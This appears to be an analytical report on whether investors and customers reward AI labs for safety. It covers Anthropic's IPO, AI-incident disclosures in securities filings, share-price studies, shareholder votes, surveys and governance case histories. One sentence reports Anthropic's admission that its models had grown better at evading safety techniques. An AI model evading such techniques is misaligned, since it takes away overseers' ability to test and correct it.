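Warnings about cybersecurity risk became less informative over time. Researchers found that companies that disclosed the risk were at first more likely to suffer breaches later. That link weakened after the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, issued guidance in 2011 and companies began to disclose the risk whether or not they were much exposed to it. AI warnings have spread even faster. The share of S&P 500 companies that named AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025.

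Chakravorti, a business professor at Tufts University, objects that Anthropic's prospectus covers harms only as possible costs to Anthropic. It mentions people's overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of human skills. He wants the company to publish a second document on the risks to everyone else. The prospectus is more useful where Anthropic was more specific than it needed to be. For example, Anthropic admitted that models had become better at evading safety techniques, though a general sentence about imperfect testing would probably have satisfied the lawyers. Readers learn something about the models from this admission, but not how much Anthropic is doing about the problem.

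### Which AI harms reach securities filings

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) is the best test of how far such warnings match real accidents. It covers 9,001 incidents from three public databases in which AI systems caused harm between January 2016 and September 2026, and 18,229 filings by 328 companies involved in at least one of those incidents. Two of Anthropic's Claude models sorted the incidents and the warnings into the same 24 types of risk, such as discrimination, security flaws and false information. On a sample of 100 incidents, the main model's labels agreed closely with a human coder's.

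The researchers then looked at the company's filings before and after each incident. If a chatbot gave false information in May, they checked whether its maker had already warned investors about false information, and whether it did so in its next filing. They could do this for 1,901 incidents.

| Warning about this type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
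| Only afterwards | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither | 950 | 50.0% |

The method favors the companies because it counts even a vague sentence about the right type of risk as a warning. Two coders checked 94 of the incidents in the first row and agreed in 89 cases that the passage described the harm that had occurred. But almost half of the valid matches relied on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole.

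Companies' disclosures depended heavily on the kind of harm. Companies warned investors of the relevant risk, before or after the incident, in 67% of cases where a system failed, made errors or came under attack, but in only 2% of cases involving harms to society, such as disinformation, damage to news media and concentration of power. In November 2024, for example, Google's chatbot told a student to die, a type of risk Alphabet had already warned investors about. The same month, changes to Google's search system cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%, and Alphabet's filings contained no matching warning before or after.

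This fits the prediction that companies pay most attention to harms that can have consequences for them. A customer can sue over a faulty product, but hardly anyone has a legal claim over a slight decline in the quality of public debate. Some results fit less well, such as the finding that companies had given no warning in 42% of cases of fraud and manipulation, although fraud has identifiable victims. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that this is because the losses usually fall on people whom a third party has deceived, and because the law largely shields platforms from liability for what others post.

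The labs' largest backers differ widely in how often their own filings warned of a risk before it led to an incident. Microsoft had warned of the relevant risk before 60% of its system failures. Amazon had done so before only 8 of its 150 incidents of any kind. An accident that would ruin a small company may be too minor to matter to Amazon's shareholders, so Amazon is not necessarily hiding anything. For the same reason, securities law puts little pressure on the largest firms to report individual AI accidents.

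Filings have improved in one respect, as the share of incidents without any matching warning fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Part of that improvement could come from companies warning about everything, as they did with cybersecurity. The researchers tested this by shuffling the types of risk among each company's incidents in the same year. If companies had scattered warnings at random, they would have warned in advance of 29% of the harms to society. They actually warned of 1%, so they do seem to choose which risks to mention.

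Companies rarely disclose more about a risk after it leads to an incident. When the incident was of a type they had already disclosed, they left the relevant passage unchanged in 45% of cases and made changes that added nothing about the risk in another 44%. They reported the incident itself in fewer than 2% of all 1,901 cases. More specific disclosure can change conduct. Injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in their financial filings, but those records gave counts of actual violations and accidents, which are more specific than a general warning about AI.

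The study covers only companies that file with the SEC, which leaves a large gap in its coverage of frontier labs. OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet, and Anthropic was among the private companies with the most. Anthropic's listing will now bring it into the data. The incident databases also depend on press coverage, and the researchers could see what companies disclosed but not what each incident cost them. A missing warning may therefore mean that the harm cost the company nothing, or that the company did not disclose the cost.

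### Share prices after AI incidents

Economists estimate such costs with event studies, which compare a share's return around an event with the return it would normally have had. For a single day the calculation is

abnormal return = R − (α + β × M)

where R is the share's return that day and M is the market's. α is the share's usual daily drift, and β measures how strongly it moves with the market. Researchers estimate both from earlier trading, often over 100 days or more. If the market falls by 1% and a share with a β of 1.2 and no drift falls by 4%, the abnormal return is −2.8%. Adding up the abnormal returns over a window, such as the day before the news to the day after, gives the estimated effect.

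There is still little research on AI incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a study by Jiang and others, which found that share prices react less to an incident if the company had already disclosed the AI risk involved. Investors may have already priced in the risk. But companies that disclose more also tend to be larger, and a single incident matters less to a large company, so disclosure may explain little of the difference.

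Studies of cyberattacks indicate the likely size of such effects. Shinichi Kamiya and colleagues (2021) found that attacks exposing customers' financial information reduced the target company's market value by roughly 1% over three days, while attacks that didn't expose such information had no clear effect. This suggests that shareholders react when customers have reason to leave or sue.

Two episodes at Alphabet produced much larger falls. On 8 February 2023 its shares fell by 7.7% after reporters noticed a factual error in an advertisement for its chatbot Bard. The Nasdaq Composite index fell by 1.7% that day, so the abnormal return was about −6% by a simple comparison. But Microsoft had presented a search engine based on OpenAI's technology the day before, and investors may have been more worried about Google falling behind than about false answers. On 26 February 2024 Alphabet fell by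 4.4%, while the index barely moved. A few days earlier, Google had stopped its Gemini chatbot from producing pictures of people because of historically inaccurate images. In both cases investors were reacting to an embarrassing product, so neither fall shows that they would punish a lab for endangering outsiders.

Ordinary price movements also hide the effect of most safety incidents on share prices. Suppose a share's abnormal return typically varies by 2% a day. Over three days it would vary by about 3.5%, so one incident would have to move the price by around 7% to stand out, or $140 billion at a company worth $2 trillion. A study of 100 unrelated incidents could detect an average effect of about 0.7%, or $14 billion each, which is still more than most accidents could cost. Failing to find an effect on the share price therefore does not show that investors are indifferent to safety.

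Until November 2026, no one could do this kind of study on OpenAI or Anthropic, because neither had publicly traded shares. Researchers will need several months of ordinary trading in Anthropic's shares before they can estimate how their price normally moves.

### Letters and a public statement before the listing

Anthropic's listing gave outsiders a chance to press the company on safety. In mid-October 2026, Levine wrote to Dario Amodei asking him to delay the IPO because of safety and security concerns (Digital Journal, *New York City pension fund asks Anthropic to delay IPO*, 2026). Levine pointed out that Anthropic had raised many of these concerns itself, and said it should resolve them before going public.

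The city's pension funds serve more than 750,000 people and held $330 billion at the end of August. Their existing exposure to Anthropic was under $10 million, according to CNBC's account of the letter, or about 0.003% of the total. That sum alone can hardly explain why Levine wrote. The funds could expect to own much more once Anthropic joined the stock indexes that many of their investments track, and Levine, as an elected official, also has political reasons to speak about AI. On 15 October Anthropic announced that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would get the same kind of access as its employees. Levine's letter probably did not prompt this, because Amodei had proposed outside auditors in September.

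Officials from Maryland, Illinois, Colorado, Connecticut and New Mexico sent a more detailed letter shortly before trading began. Eastmoney's *Anthropic questioned before its listing* (2026, in Chinese) sets out their three requests:

1. Anthropic should explain how it will manage the extreme dangers it warns about, including loss of human control over its models.
2. It should set an end date for the founders' special voting rights and disclose more about how the trust works.
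3. It should publish a report on how delaying a model would affect its revenue, cash, debt payments and profit.

The request for a report on delays is the most useful of these for judging investors' influence. Anthropic's minimum payments to cloud providers would continue during a safety pause, but no outsider knows how long a pause it could afford. A published estimate would let investors plan for a pause, and would make it harder for Anthropic to cite safety while avoiding a delay for financial reasons. The request about voting rights could work against safety, because it would give public shareholders more power and the officials could not be sure that the other shareholders would use it to ask for more caution.

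Some such letters raise concerns other than safety. In May 2026 Levine joined the New York State comptroller and the head of California's largest public pension fund in objecting to SpaceX's planned governance terms, which they described as exceptionally favourable to its managers (NYC Comptroller (2026)). The case against Anthropic's listing was also partly financial. Scherer (2026), in *The SEC Should Block Anthropic’s IPO to Protect the Public*, argued that ordinary savers would lose money when nearly $900 billion in spending commitments came due, and that nobody had formally audited the company's 2026 results.

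The broadest attack came on 18 November, the day before trading began, in *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026), organised by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. Its signatories declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build AI that improves itself, an outcome it had warned about, and of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while weakening its own pledges. They included the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

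Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, notes that the statement's signatories include both researchers who fear AI and people who want it built as fast as possible. Some of them lead AI companies and might gain from a weaker Anthropic. The statement shows that Anthropic's safety reputation is contested among experts. It is poor evidence about investors, because the signatories asserted that Anthropic's safety branding attracts investors without measuring how much.

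The Center for AI Safety compared what Anthropic told different audiences and alleged that the company warns the public about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as a core advantage. If that is right, Anthropic expects at least some shareholders to value speed. It could also expect others to value caution, and try to appeal to both.

### The share sale as a test

*Anthropic IPO tests AI safety promises as profits loom* (Ortutay, 2026) described the listing as a test of whether the company's safety promises would survive shareholder pressure. The listing also tested whether doubts about safety would deter buyers, and they did not visibly do so. Anthropic and a few existing shareholders sold 980 million shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic had originally planned to offer 825 million shares at $70 to $78, according to *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets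 steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026). The sale raised about $81 billion, a quarter more than the original plan would have raised at its highest price.

Anthropic's shares first traded at $111.50 on 19 November, 34% above the offer price, and had slipped to about $107 by midday (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). At the opening price, buyers in the offer had a combined paper gain of about $28 billion. SpaceX had opened only 11% above its offer price in June.

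The sale does not show whether investors believed the critics or cared about safety, because their view of safety cannot be separated from their other reasons for buying. There was no otherwise similar company with the same revenue and a worse safety reputation, or with the same reputation and no hostile statement, to compare with Anthropic. The shares also had no public price before 18 November, so nobody can measure the change. Informal trading had pointed to a first-day gain of 27%, and the shares opened higher than that, but the difference could have come from the wider market, where the Nasdaq Composite rose by more than 1% after the opening.

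Investors also disagreed widely about the company's value. In October the research firm New Constructs said it might be worth as little as $144 billion, less than a tenth of its $1.5 trillion valuation at the offer price. If worries about safety had lowered the price by 5%, the company's valuation would have fallen by $75 billion, but even a fall that large would have been hard to detect amid the other disagreements. Professional investors mostly expressed financial doubts. Will Hobbs of the investment firm Brooks Macdonald told Krudy that the valuation was "too rich for our tastes", citing uncertainty about the size of the market and Anthropic's ability to keep competitors out.

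Investors' beliefs about catastrophe are hard to infer from a share price. Someone who thinks AI might end civilisation has little financial reason to avoid Anthropic, because shares in other companies would also be worthless after such a disaster. If the disaster does not happen, Anthropic may be extremely profitable. This investor could fully agree with the statement and still buy shares. The price should respond more to the risk of smaller accidents that ruin one lab but not its rivals, though Anthropic's investors had seen no such accident by which to judge that risk.

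The statement might even have encouraged some buyers. Although people who fear the technology would see racing to build self-improving AI first as a serious charge against Anthropic, it resembles a growth plan to investors who want to profit. By 27 November the price was around $90, well below the first trade but still above the offer price. Short-term trading, profit-taking or second thoughts about the valuation could explain the fall.

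### Votes on AI at the large technology firms

Shareholder votes are a more direct measure of investors' views on safety. In the United States, a shareholder with a fairly small holding can put a proposal to a company's annual meeting. Most such proposals are advisory, so a majority vote would put pressure on the board but not bind it. The levels of support below come from the companies' published results for several meetings and are rounded to the nearest percentage point.

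| Meeting | Request | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, May 2019 | Stop selling facial recognition to governments unless the board finds that it does not threaten civil rights | 2% |
| Amazon, May 2019 | Report on the risks of its facial recognition | 28% |
| Microsoft, December 2023 | Report on misinformation from generative AI | 21% |
| Amazon, May 2024 | Create a board committee on AI | 10% |
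| Meta, May 2024 | Report on misinformation from generative AI | 17% |
| Alphabet, June 2024 | Report on misinformation from generative AI | 18% |
| Microsoft, December 2024 | Report on the sourcing of data for AI | 36% |

The figures for Alphabet and Meta understate the support among outside shareholders. Alphabet's founders held about 51% of its votes and Mark Zuckerberg about 61% of Meta's. If they voted against the proposals, as their boards recommended, at least 36% of the other votes at Alphabet and 43% at Meta were in favour. Many large investors evidently wanted more information about the risks of AI and were willing to vote against management's advice to get it.

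Shareholders were much less willing to give up sales. At Amazon's 2019 meeting, they voted on two proposals about the same technology, and support for a report was more than ten times the support for restricting sales. The restriction might have cost Amazon revenue, while the report would have cost it very little. A proposal to delay an AI model would resemble the restriction and would probably attract a similar vote.

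None of these proposals concerned extreme dangers or the companies' investments in OpenAI and Anthropic. Amazon's shareholders could ask its board to report on how Anthropic tests its models, and the board could use Amazon's commercial relationship with Anthropic to request the information. Anthropic's public shareholders can now make proposals too, but the founders have enough votes to defeat any of them.

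## Surveys, experiments and sales: whether customers pay for safety

Shareholders of large technology firms have voted for reports on AI's risks but rarely for giving up sales. Customers make a similar choice when they pick a model, because a careful lab may charge more, refuse more requests or release its models later. A safety reputation earns money for the lab's backers only if enough customers accept those drawbacks.

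Customers can mean at least three things by safety. A hospital may want accurate answers and privacy for its patients' records. An airline may worry that its customer-service chatbot will insult passengers and that screenshots will reach the newspapers. Other buyers may want to reward a lab for lowering the danger AI poses to the world, for example by training its models to refuse to help with weapons.

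The hospital and the airline get most of the benefit of what they pay for, but a company that pays a careful lab extra to make a catastrophe less likely gets only a tiny share. So even a buyer who takes the danger seriously has little financial reason to pay extra.

### What business buyers say they want

In 2024 the venture fund Menlo Ventures surveyed 600 people who make technology decisions at companies with 50 or more employees, according to Newsio's *Business spending on AI surged 500% this year to $13.8 billion* (2024). Willison (2024) quotes the reasons they gave for moving to a new model. "Security and safety considerations" came first at 46%, followed by price (44%), performance (42%) and expanded capabilities (41%).

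The order of the answers means little because, with 600 respondents, random error alone could move each figure by about four percentage points. The top answer also combined two concerns, so someone who worried only about stolen data would have chosen it, while respondents who cared about performance or capabilities were split between two separate answers. Menlo invests in Anthropic and gains if people believe buyers want safety. Yet its report also said that some companies had switched to Anthropic when Claude 3.5 Sonnet became the best model available.

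Kong (2025), which sells software for managing companies' connections to AI models, commissioned a survey with clearer wording. In it, 31% of respondents named "security and data privacy compliance" as their top factor in choosing a supplier. Their concern was their own data and legal duties.

The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, surveyed a non-random sample of 100 senior executives at companies with yearly revenue of at least $500 million. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026), in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, report that those who used Anthropic's models for software and data analysis consistently cited rapid gains in capability. About 65% of the executives surveyed preferred established suppliers where possible, partly because they trusted them and partly because their products were easier to buy and connect to existing systems. But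 the share willing to get models directly from the labs doubled in two years to about 80%. If most large companies now trust the labs enough to deal with them directly, trust does less to distinguish one lab from another.

Menlo Ventures' latest report on business spending, *2026* (2026), similarly concludes that for now "money follows capability". Menlo invests in Anthropic, and the investor behind the other survey backs OpenAI. They have opposite interests in how people explain Anthropic's growth, so their agreement is more convincing than either survey alone.

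### The cost of an embarrassing chatbot

*RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows why a business might care about a model's behaviour even if its own data are secure. The researchers reviewed more than 700 reported AI incidents and collected 68 conversations in which a chatbot or similar system had misbehaved. They recorded the most serious harm to the business that had deployed the system as damage to its reputation in almost 90% of cases, legal liability in most of the others, and financial loss in only two. About a fifth of the reputation cases were severe, and businesses such as the parcel company DPD often took the chatbot offline.

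The 90% figure is weak evidence about chatbot failures in general, because the researchers could use only conversations that had become public. Suppose businesses suffer 1,000 failures that quietly cost them money and 50 that embarrass them. If researchers find 2% of the quiet failures and 80% of the embarrassing ones, they will collect 20 and 40 respectively. Reputation damage would then make up two-thirds of their collection but less than 5% of all failures. Le Jeune and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably affected the result. They also recorded only one harm per incident, which hides smaller financial losses. They work for Giskard AI, which tests AI systems and benefits if businesses fear such failures.

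Despite the publicity, the business made no known change to its system in 69% of the incidents. It may have expected the story to pass, or judged that a fix would cost more than the bad publicity would.

A business that wants to protect its brand cannot easily do so alone. The researchers blamed flaws in the underlying model for 76% of the incidents and deliberate abuse by users for 15%. When they tried ten commercial and specialist moderation systems on the conversations, the systems left a significant gap in protection. Businesses can add their own safeguards, as economic models of the AI supply chain assume, but these results give them a reason to pay for a model that behaves well without them.

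### What people would pay in an experiment

Choice experiments can estimate how much people would pay for particular protections without asking them directly. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. Each chose six times between two imaginary subscription plans, with the option to reject both. The plans varied randomly in monthly price and in whether employees could read users' conversations, whether the company trained models on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content.

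Zou used a standard statistical model in which each feature adds to or subtracts from a plan's appeal. An extra dollar a month made people about 1 percentage point less likely to choose a plan, while a promise that no human would read their conversations made them 11.6 points more likely. Dividing the promise's effect by the effect of one dollar gives it a value of about $11 a month.

| Promise | Average value per month | For non-sensitive tasks | For highly sensitive tasks |
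|---|---|---|---|
| No human reads conversations | $11.20 | $9.45 | $15.24 |
| No sponsored answers | $6.46 | About the same | About the same |
| No training on conversations | $2.97 | $2.42 | $4.35 |

These are large sums for products that many people use for free. But nobody in the experiment had to pay, and Zou left out the choices in which people rejected both plans. Price was also the most common main reason for a choice, at 38%.

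*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) reports an experiment with real stakes and 610 participants. They used a simulated online shop whose AI offered useful personal recommendations but might leak their data to a pricing algorithm, which could then charge them more. They then bid for a label that would show with certainty whether a future AI system handled data safely. On average they offered slightly more than the label would be worth to someone who calculated perfectly. So people may pay for an honest audit when they understand what a failure would cost them.

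Real labels are harder to interpret. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) reviews earlier research on certificates. Security seals made people trust online shops more, but a 2024 study found that certification labels for AI had no effect. Buyers may not know what an AI label covers or whether the body that issued it is competent.

All these experiments concern protection for the buyer, so their results cannot be used to estimate how much anyone would pay a lab to spend another month testing whether its model helps terrorists.

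### What people do about privacy

People act on their concerns much less than their answers suggest. More than 80% of Zou's respondents were concerned about how companies used their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. One possible explanation is that roughly 60% did not know whether their assistant's maker trained on their conversations. Those who did know used more protective tools, such as temporary chats, and this knowledge predicted their behaviour better than concern did. But people who want privacy have more reason to read the policy, so the causation could run the other way. Some protections are also free, so a person who has never paid for privacy may still value it.

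*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed people about AI agents that carry out tasks for their users. Concern about privacy did not predict whether people would pay at all, but among those willing to make a one-time payment, the more concerned offered somewhat more. Trust in AI predicted willingness to pay a monthly fee, with an odds ratio of 1.52. If one person had a 50% chance of being willing to pay, a similar person with one more unit of trust would have about a 60% chance. A lab that inspires trust might therefore gain subscribers, but the survey asked about trust in AI generally, and people who like AI may both trust it and want to buy it.

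### Anthropic's growth among businesses

Sales data show what customers buy rather than what they say they would buy, but not why they buy it. Ramp, an expense-management company, publishes the share of US businesses on its platform that pay each lab. The series below runs from Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* (2025) to an update by its lead economist, Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*. Many businesses pay both labs.

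| Month | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 14.3% | 35.8% |
| January 2026 | 19.5% | 35.9% |
| February 2026 | 24.4% | About 35% |
| March 2026 | 30.6% | 35.2% |
| April 2026 | 34.4% | 32.3% |
| June 2026 | 42.4% | 39.5% |
| October 2026 | 44.8% | 40.6% |

Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* explains that the company changed its method during this period. The change may account for much of the jump in both labs' figures between April and June. The table also counts customers rather than how much they spend. Kharazian found that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from companies on Ramp.

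Coding explains Anthropic's growth better than its safety reputation does, even though many customers see Anthropic as the safer of the two companies. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October 2026. In Zou's survey, Claude was the main assistant for 33% of users who used AI for coding, but only 7% of all users.

The pattern across industries also points to coding as Anthropic's main attraction. In the spring of 2026, Kharazian's *What drives AI adoption?* found Anthropic ahead of OpenAI among companies backed by venture capital (66% to 59%) and in the information sector (63% to 54%). Anthropic led by less in finance and professional services, and OpenAI led in all other sectors, which would include health care. If customers chose Anthropic mainly for safety, Anthropic should have led in both finance and health care, which have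 strict rules and sensitive data.

Low prices cannot explain Anthropic's growth, because its products often cost more. According to Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?*, OpenAI's coding tool Codex was roughly as good as Anthropic's Claude Code and cheaper. Yet Anthropic won about 70% of its head-to-head contests with OpenAI for businesses buying AI for the first time, while it was turning customers away for lack of compute. Kharazian suggested that Claude had become fashionable, helped by publicity around Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

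This is the best sign in the sales data that Anthropic can charge for something other than measured performance, as the theory of reputation predicts, but customers may not be paying for safety. Kharazian's view that the two products were equally good was one economist's judgement, and programmers who thought Anthropic's was better would have been paying for quality. *State of AI* (2026), a study of how developers use models on the marketplace OpenRouter, found that demand responded only weakly to price. It suggests that users pay more for a model that is much better or has "a trust advantage", but usage data alone cannot show which of these they are paying for.

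Customers have not been especially loyal either. Anthropic kept gaining in April despite outages and usage limits, but Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* warned that switching between the labs' coding products cost almost nothing. By August OpenAI was catching up again, and Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026) described businesses moving between labs according to performance, price and limits on the use of their data. SpaceXAI grew fastest in October, when 6.3% of businesses paid for its products, up from 4.1% a month earlier. It has no comparable reputation for caution, and Kharazian credits its growth to coding and a popular agent.

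Spending by customer-service departments could make safety more important commercially. It rose from 0.8% of the classified total in June to 13.3% in October, possibly because companies were installing more chatbots that talk to the public. These companies have the most to fear from a chatbot embarrassing them, but they may also prefer cheaper and faster models. Their choices over the next year should show how much they will pay to protect their brands.

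### Switching after the Pentagon dispute

The clearest chance to see how customers respond to a lab's principles came at the end of February 2026. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to loosen its safeguards for military use, and OpenAI then announced an agreement with the Pentagon. Anthropic's Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States on 28 February, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026).

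*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports figures from the app-tracking firm Sensor Tower for the first few days. The number of Americans removing ChatGPT from their phones almost quadrupled in one day, rising by 295%. But few people delete an app on an ordinary day. If one user in 1,000 normally does so, the rise would bring the number to about four in 1,000. ChatGPT had only 2% fewer daily users in the United States than a week before.

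Claude's daily users in the United States rose by 12%, 5% and 8% on three successive days, or about 27% in total, and its revenue from in-app subscriptions also jumped. This was a large gain for Claude, but ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times the size of Claude's. If that ratio held in the United States, the number of users Claude gained equalled less than 0.5% of ChatGPT's audience there. Claude was also rising before the dispute peaked. By 22 February, it had already made most of its climb from 124th place in Apple's US app rankings.

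Business customers show a similar pattern. Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026) recorded a gain of 2.8 percentage points in Anthropic's share in January. The share rose another 4.9 points in February, nearly all of it before the blacklisting, and Ramp recorded a gain of 6.3 points in March, the first full month afterwards. If Anthropic would otherwise have repeated February's gain, the dispute could have added about 1.4 points. But the monthly gain had already grown by about 2 points from January to February, and another such increase would have brought March's gain to about 7 points without any dispute. OpenAI's share hardly changed in March, though it fell in April.

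Anthropic did not visibly lose business customers by defying the government, which matters to investors who feared it would. The figures are weaker evidence that customers rewarded it for safety. Some people who switched may have objected to President Trump or to military work in general, and others may have heard of Claude for the first time. Downloads of Google's Gemini also grew faster than usual that weekend, though Google had no part in the dispute.

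The dispute does not seem to have given Claude a strong reputation among the wider public. In Zou's survey four months later, 76% of Claude's users ranked it among the three assistants they trusted most, but only 41% of people who knew of it and didn't use it did. The equivalent figures for non-users of ChatGPT and Gemini were 54% and 60%. People who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT preferred Claude by 59% to 41%, which may mean that using Claude builds trust or that people who already trust it are the ones who try it.

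## Case histories: decisions in which money and safety met

Anthropic kept its business customers after it defied the Pentagon in February 2026, but its investors had to respond before they could know it would. Some wanted it to make peace, others wanted it to hold firm, and several of the largest kept quiet. Press reports of the investors' conversations are detailed enough to compare what they wanted with what Anthropic did. Court records allow the same comparison for OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023. Four other decisions, at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, are less well documented.

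### DeepMind's attempt to leave Google's control

DeepMind's founders spent years asking Google for more independence because, according to the *Wall Street Journal*, they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build.

Google owned DeepMind, so it could refuse. It also had an obvious commercial reason to, because it was paying for DeepMind's staff and computers and would have given up control of the results by agreeing. No public evidence suggests that Google was trying to block a particular safety measure.

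The refusal mattered later, when Google agreed to let the US military use its models for essentially any purpose, including autonomous weapons. *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, reports that Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind, tried to prevent the agreement, failed and resigned. By the same account, DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis had sold the company on condition that nothing like this would happen. An independent DeepMind could have refused the military's terms, though it might have accepted them because other labs wanted the work.

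In August 2026 Hassabis gave up his title as DeepMind's chief executive. Google said he would concentrate on science and long-term strategy. Three DeepMind engineers told Fortune that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in California, and that the lab was losing some of its independence (*How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling*, 2026). As the headline suggests, Google had reason to be unhappy with DeepMind's products, which explains the change at least as well as any disagreement about safety.

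### Microsoft's money and OpenAI's priorities

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft made many of their private messages public. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, accused it of betraying its charitable mission and Microsoft of helping. In May 2026 a federal jury in Oakland found that he had sued too late, so it did not decide whether he was right, according to *Could anything but profit steer AI*. The exhibits and sworn testimony are still the best evidence of how an investor has dealt with a frontier lab.

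Microsoft had some formal power over OpenAI from its first investment. GeekWire, a technology news site, went through more than 200 of the documents and found an OpenAI memo from June 2019 describing investors' approval rights over "Major Decisions". These included changes to the company's structure, payments to partners, and any merger or dissolution. Microsoft had contributed 85% of the investors' money, so it could veto all of them. None of the examples concerns the testing or release of models.

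The next investment gave Microsoft a different kind of influence. Mira Murati, then an OpenAI vice president, wrote in her notes that the goal people inside the company cited most in 2022 was $100 million of revenue. Altman had told employees that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Kevin Scott, its technology chief, said OpenAI must reach this figure to justify another investment of up to $10 billion. OpenAI, which had said three years earlier that building a product would mean changing its focus, enlarged its sales team and built up its business with large companies.

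Murati's notes give the clearest known example of a funding round changing a lab's priorities, although they record Microsoft's demand only as Altman relayed it. He may have wanted the target himself and found it useful to say that Microsoft insisted on it. The notes also don't show that anyone cut back safety testing to reach the target.

Microsoft also encouraged OpenAI to charge for ChatGPT soon after its release, though OpenAI already planned to do so. In January 2023 Altman asked Nadella when he would like the paid version to start, and Nadella replied that "sooner is best". Altman himself wanted to hurry because OpenAI was short of computing capacity. It could serve only 6 million users a day and had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up. The subscription went on sale on 1 February.

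Microsoft bypassed, at least once, the joint deployment safety board that it and OpenAI had to review new models before release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the *New York Times* in 2024 that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on users in India without the board's approval. Microsoft first disputed this and later confirmed it. The test was small, but it shows that a backer with its own products can create risks that the lab's managers never approved.

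### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November 2023 and reinstated him the following Tuesday. Investors had no part in the dismissal. Murati, the board's choice for interim chief executive, told Nadella and Scott about it only 10 to 15 minutes before Altman found out.

The directors complained that they could not trust or supervise Altman. Helen Toner, one of the four who removed him, testified that the problem was "his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight", according to Fortune (2026). She and fellow director Tasha McCauley had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. McCauley called it "extremely concerning" to find out about a major release that way.

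Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and another of the four, had prepared a 52-page memo for the independent directors that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". In *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, a partial record of his sworn testimony in October 2025, he said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, and had waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly to Altman. Part of the memo concerned what Altman had told Murati about a safety review of GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever admitted that he had relied on Murati's account and did not know whether the model had gone through the review.

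The dismissal was therefore only indirectly about safety. A board cannot judge whether a model is safe to release if it cannot rely on what the chief executive tells it, but the directors were not trying to stop a particular model.

By Saturday evening, Microsoft's lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc. (for "Responsible Artificial Intelligence"), that could employ Altman and anyone who followed him. On Sunday night Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and key colleagues. He later confirmed that hiring the whole team would have cost roughly $25 billion, enough to match employees' pay and the shares they had yet to receive.

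Nadella testified that this was not his preferred outcome, and that the worst outcome would have been for OpenAI's people to join a competitor. According to Courthouse News, he also wanted to keep Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, from starting a new company or going to Google or xAI. He had a business to protect, since many of Microsoft's products ran on OpenAI's models. But his offer greatly weakened the board, because employees could now threaten to resign without risking their careers or most of their wealth, and nearly all of them made that threat.

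A pending share sale gave employees another reason to want Altman back. Investors led by the venture fund Thrive Capital were about to buy employees' shares at a valuation of $86 billion for OpenAI. Clark, Holmes and Victor reported on the Saturday that the sale was in doubt, in *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing*. According to an extract in The Loadstar, three former employees who had planned to sell no longer expected the sale to happen, or expected a lower price.

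Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that the share sale was back on track once Altman returned. Investors planned to buy up to $1 billion of shares, and possibly more. OpenAI had about 770 employees, so $1 billion would average about $1.3 million each, though former employees and early investors could sell too. Staff could see what the dismissal might cost them without Thrive having to tell them.

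Employees may also have revolted for reasons other than money. Scott wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of them had already contacted Altman and Brockman to express loyalty and say they would resign. Many did so before Microsoft made its public offer. The board had also given employees no specific reason for dismissing Altman. Sutskever blamed a rushed process on the directors' inexperience. He said he signed the letter supporting Altman's return to try to save the company, and had not worried about his own shares. Toner told executives that OpenAI's destruction could be consistent with its mission, which is unlikely to have reassured employees.

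The board's alternatives were poor as well. Over the same weekend it discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever opposed the merger and recalled that the talks ended very quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

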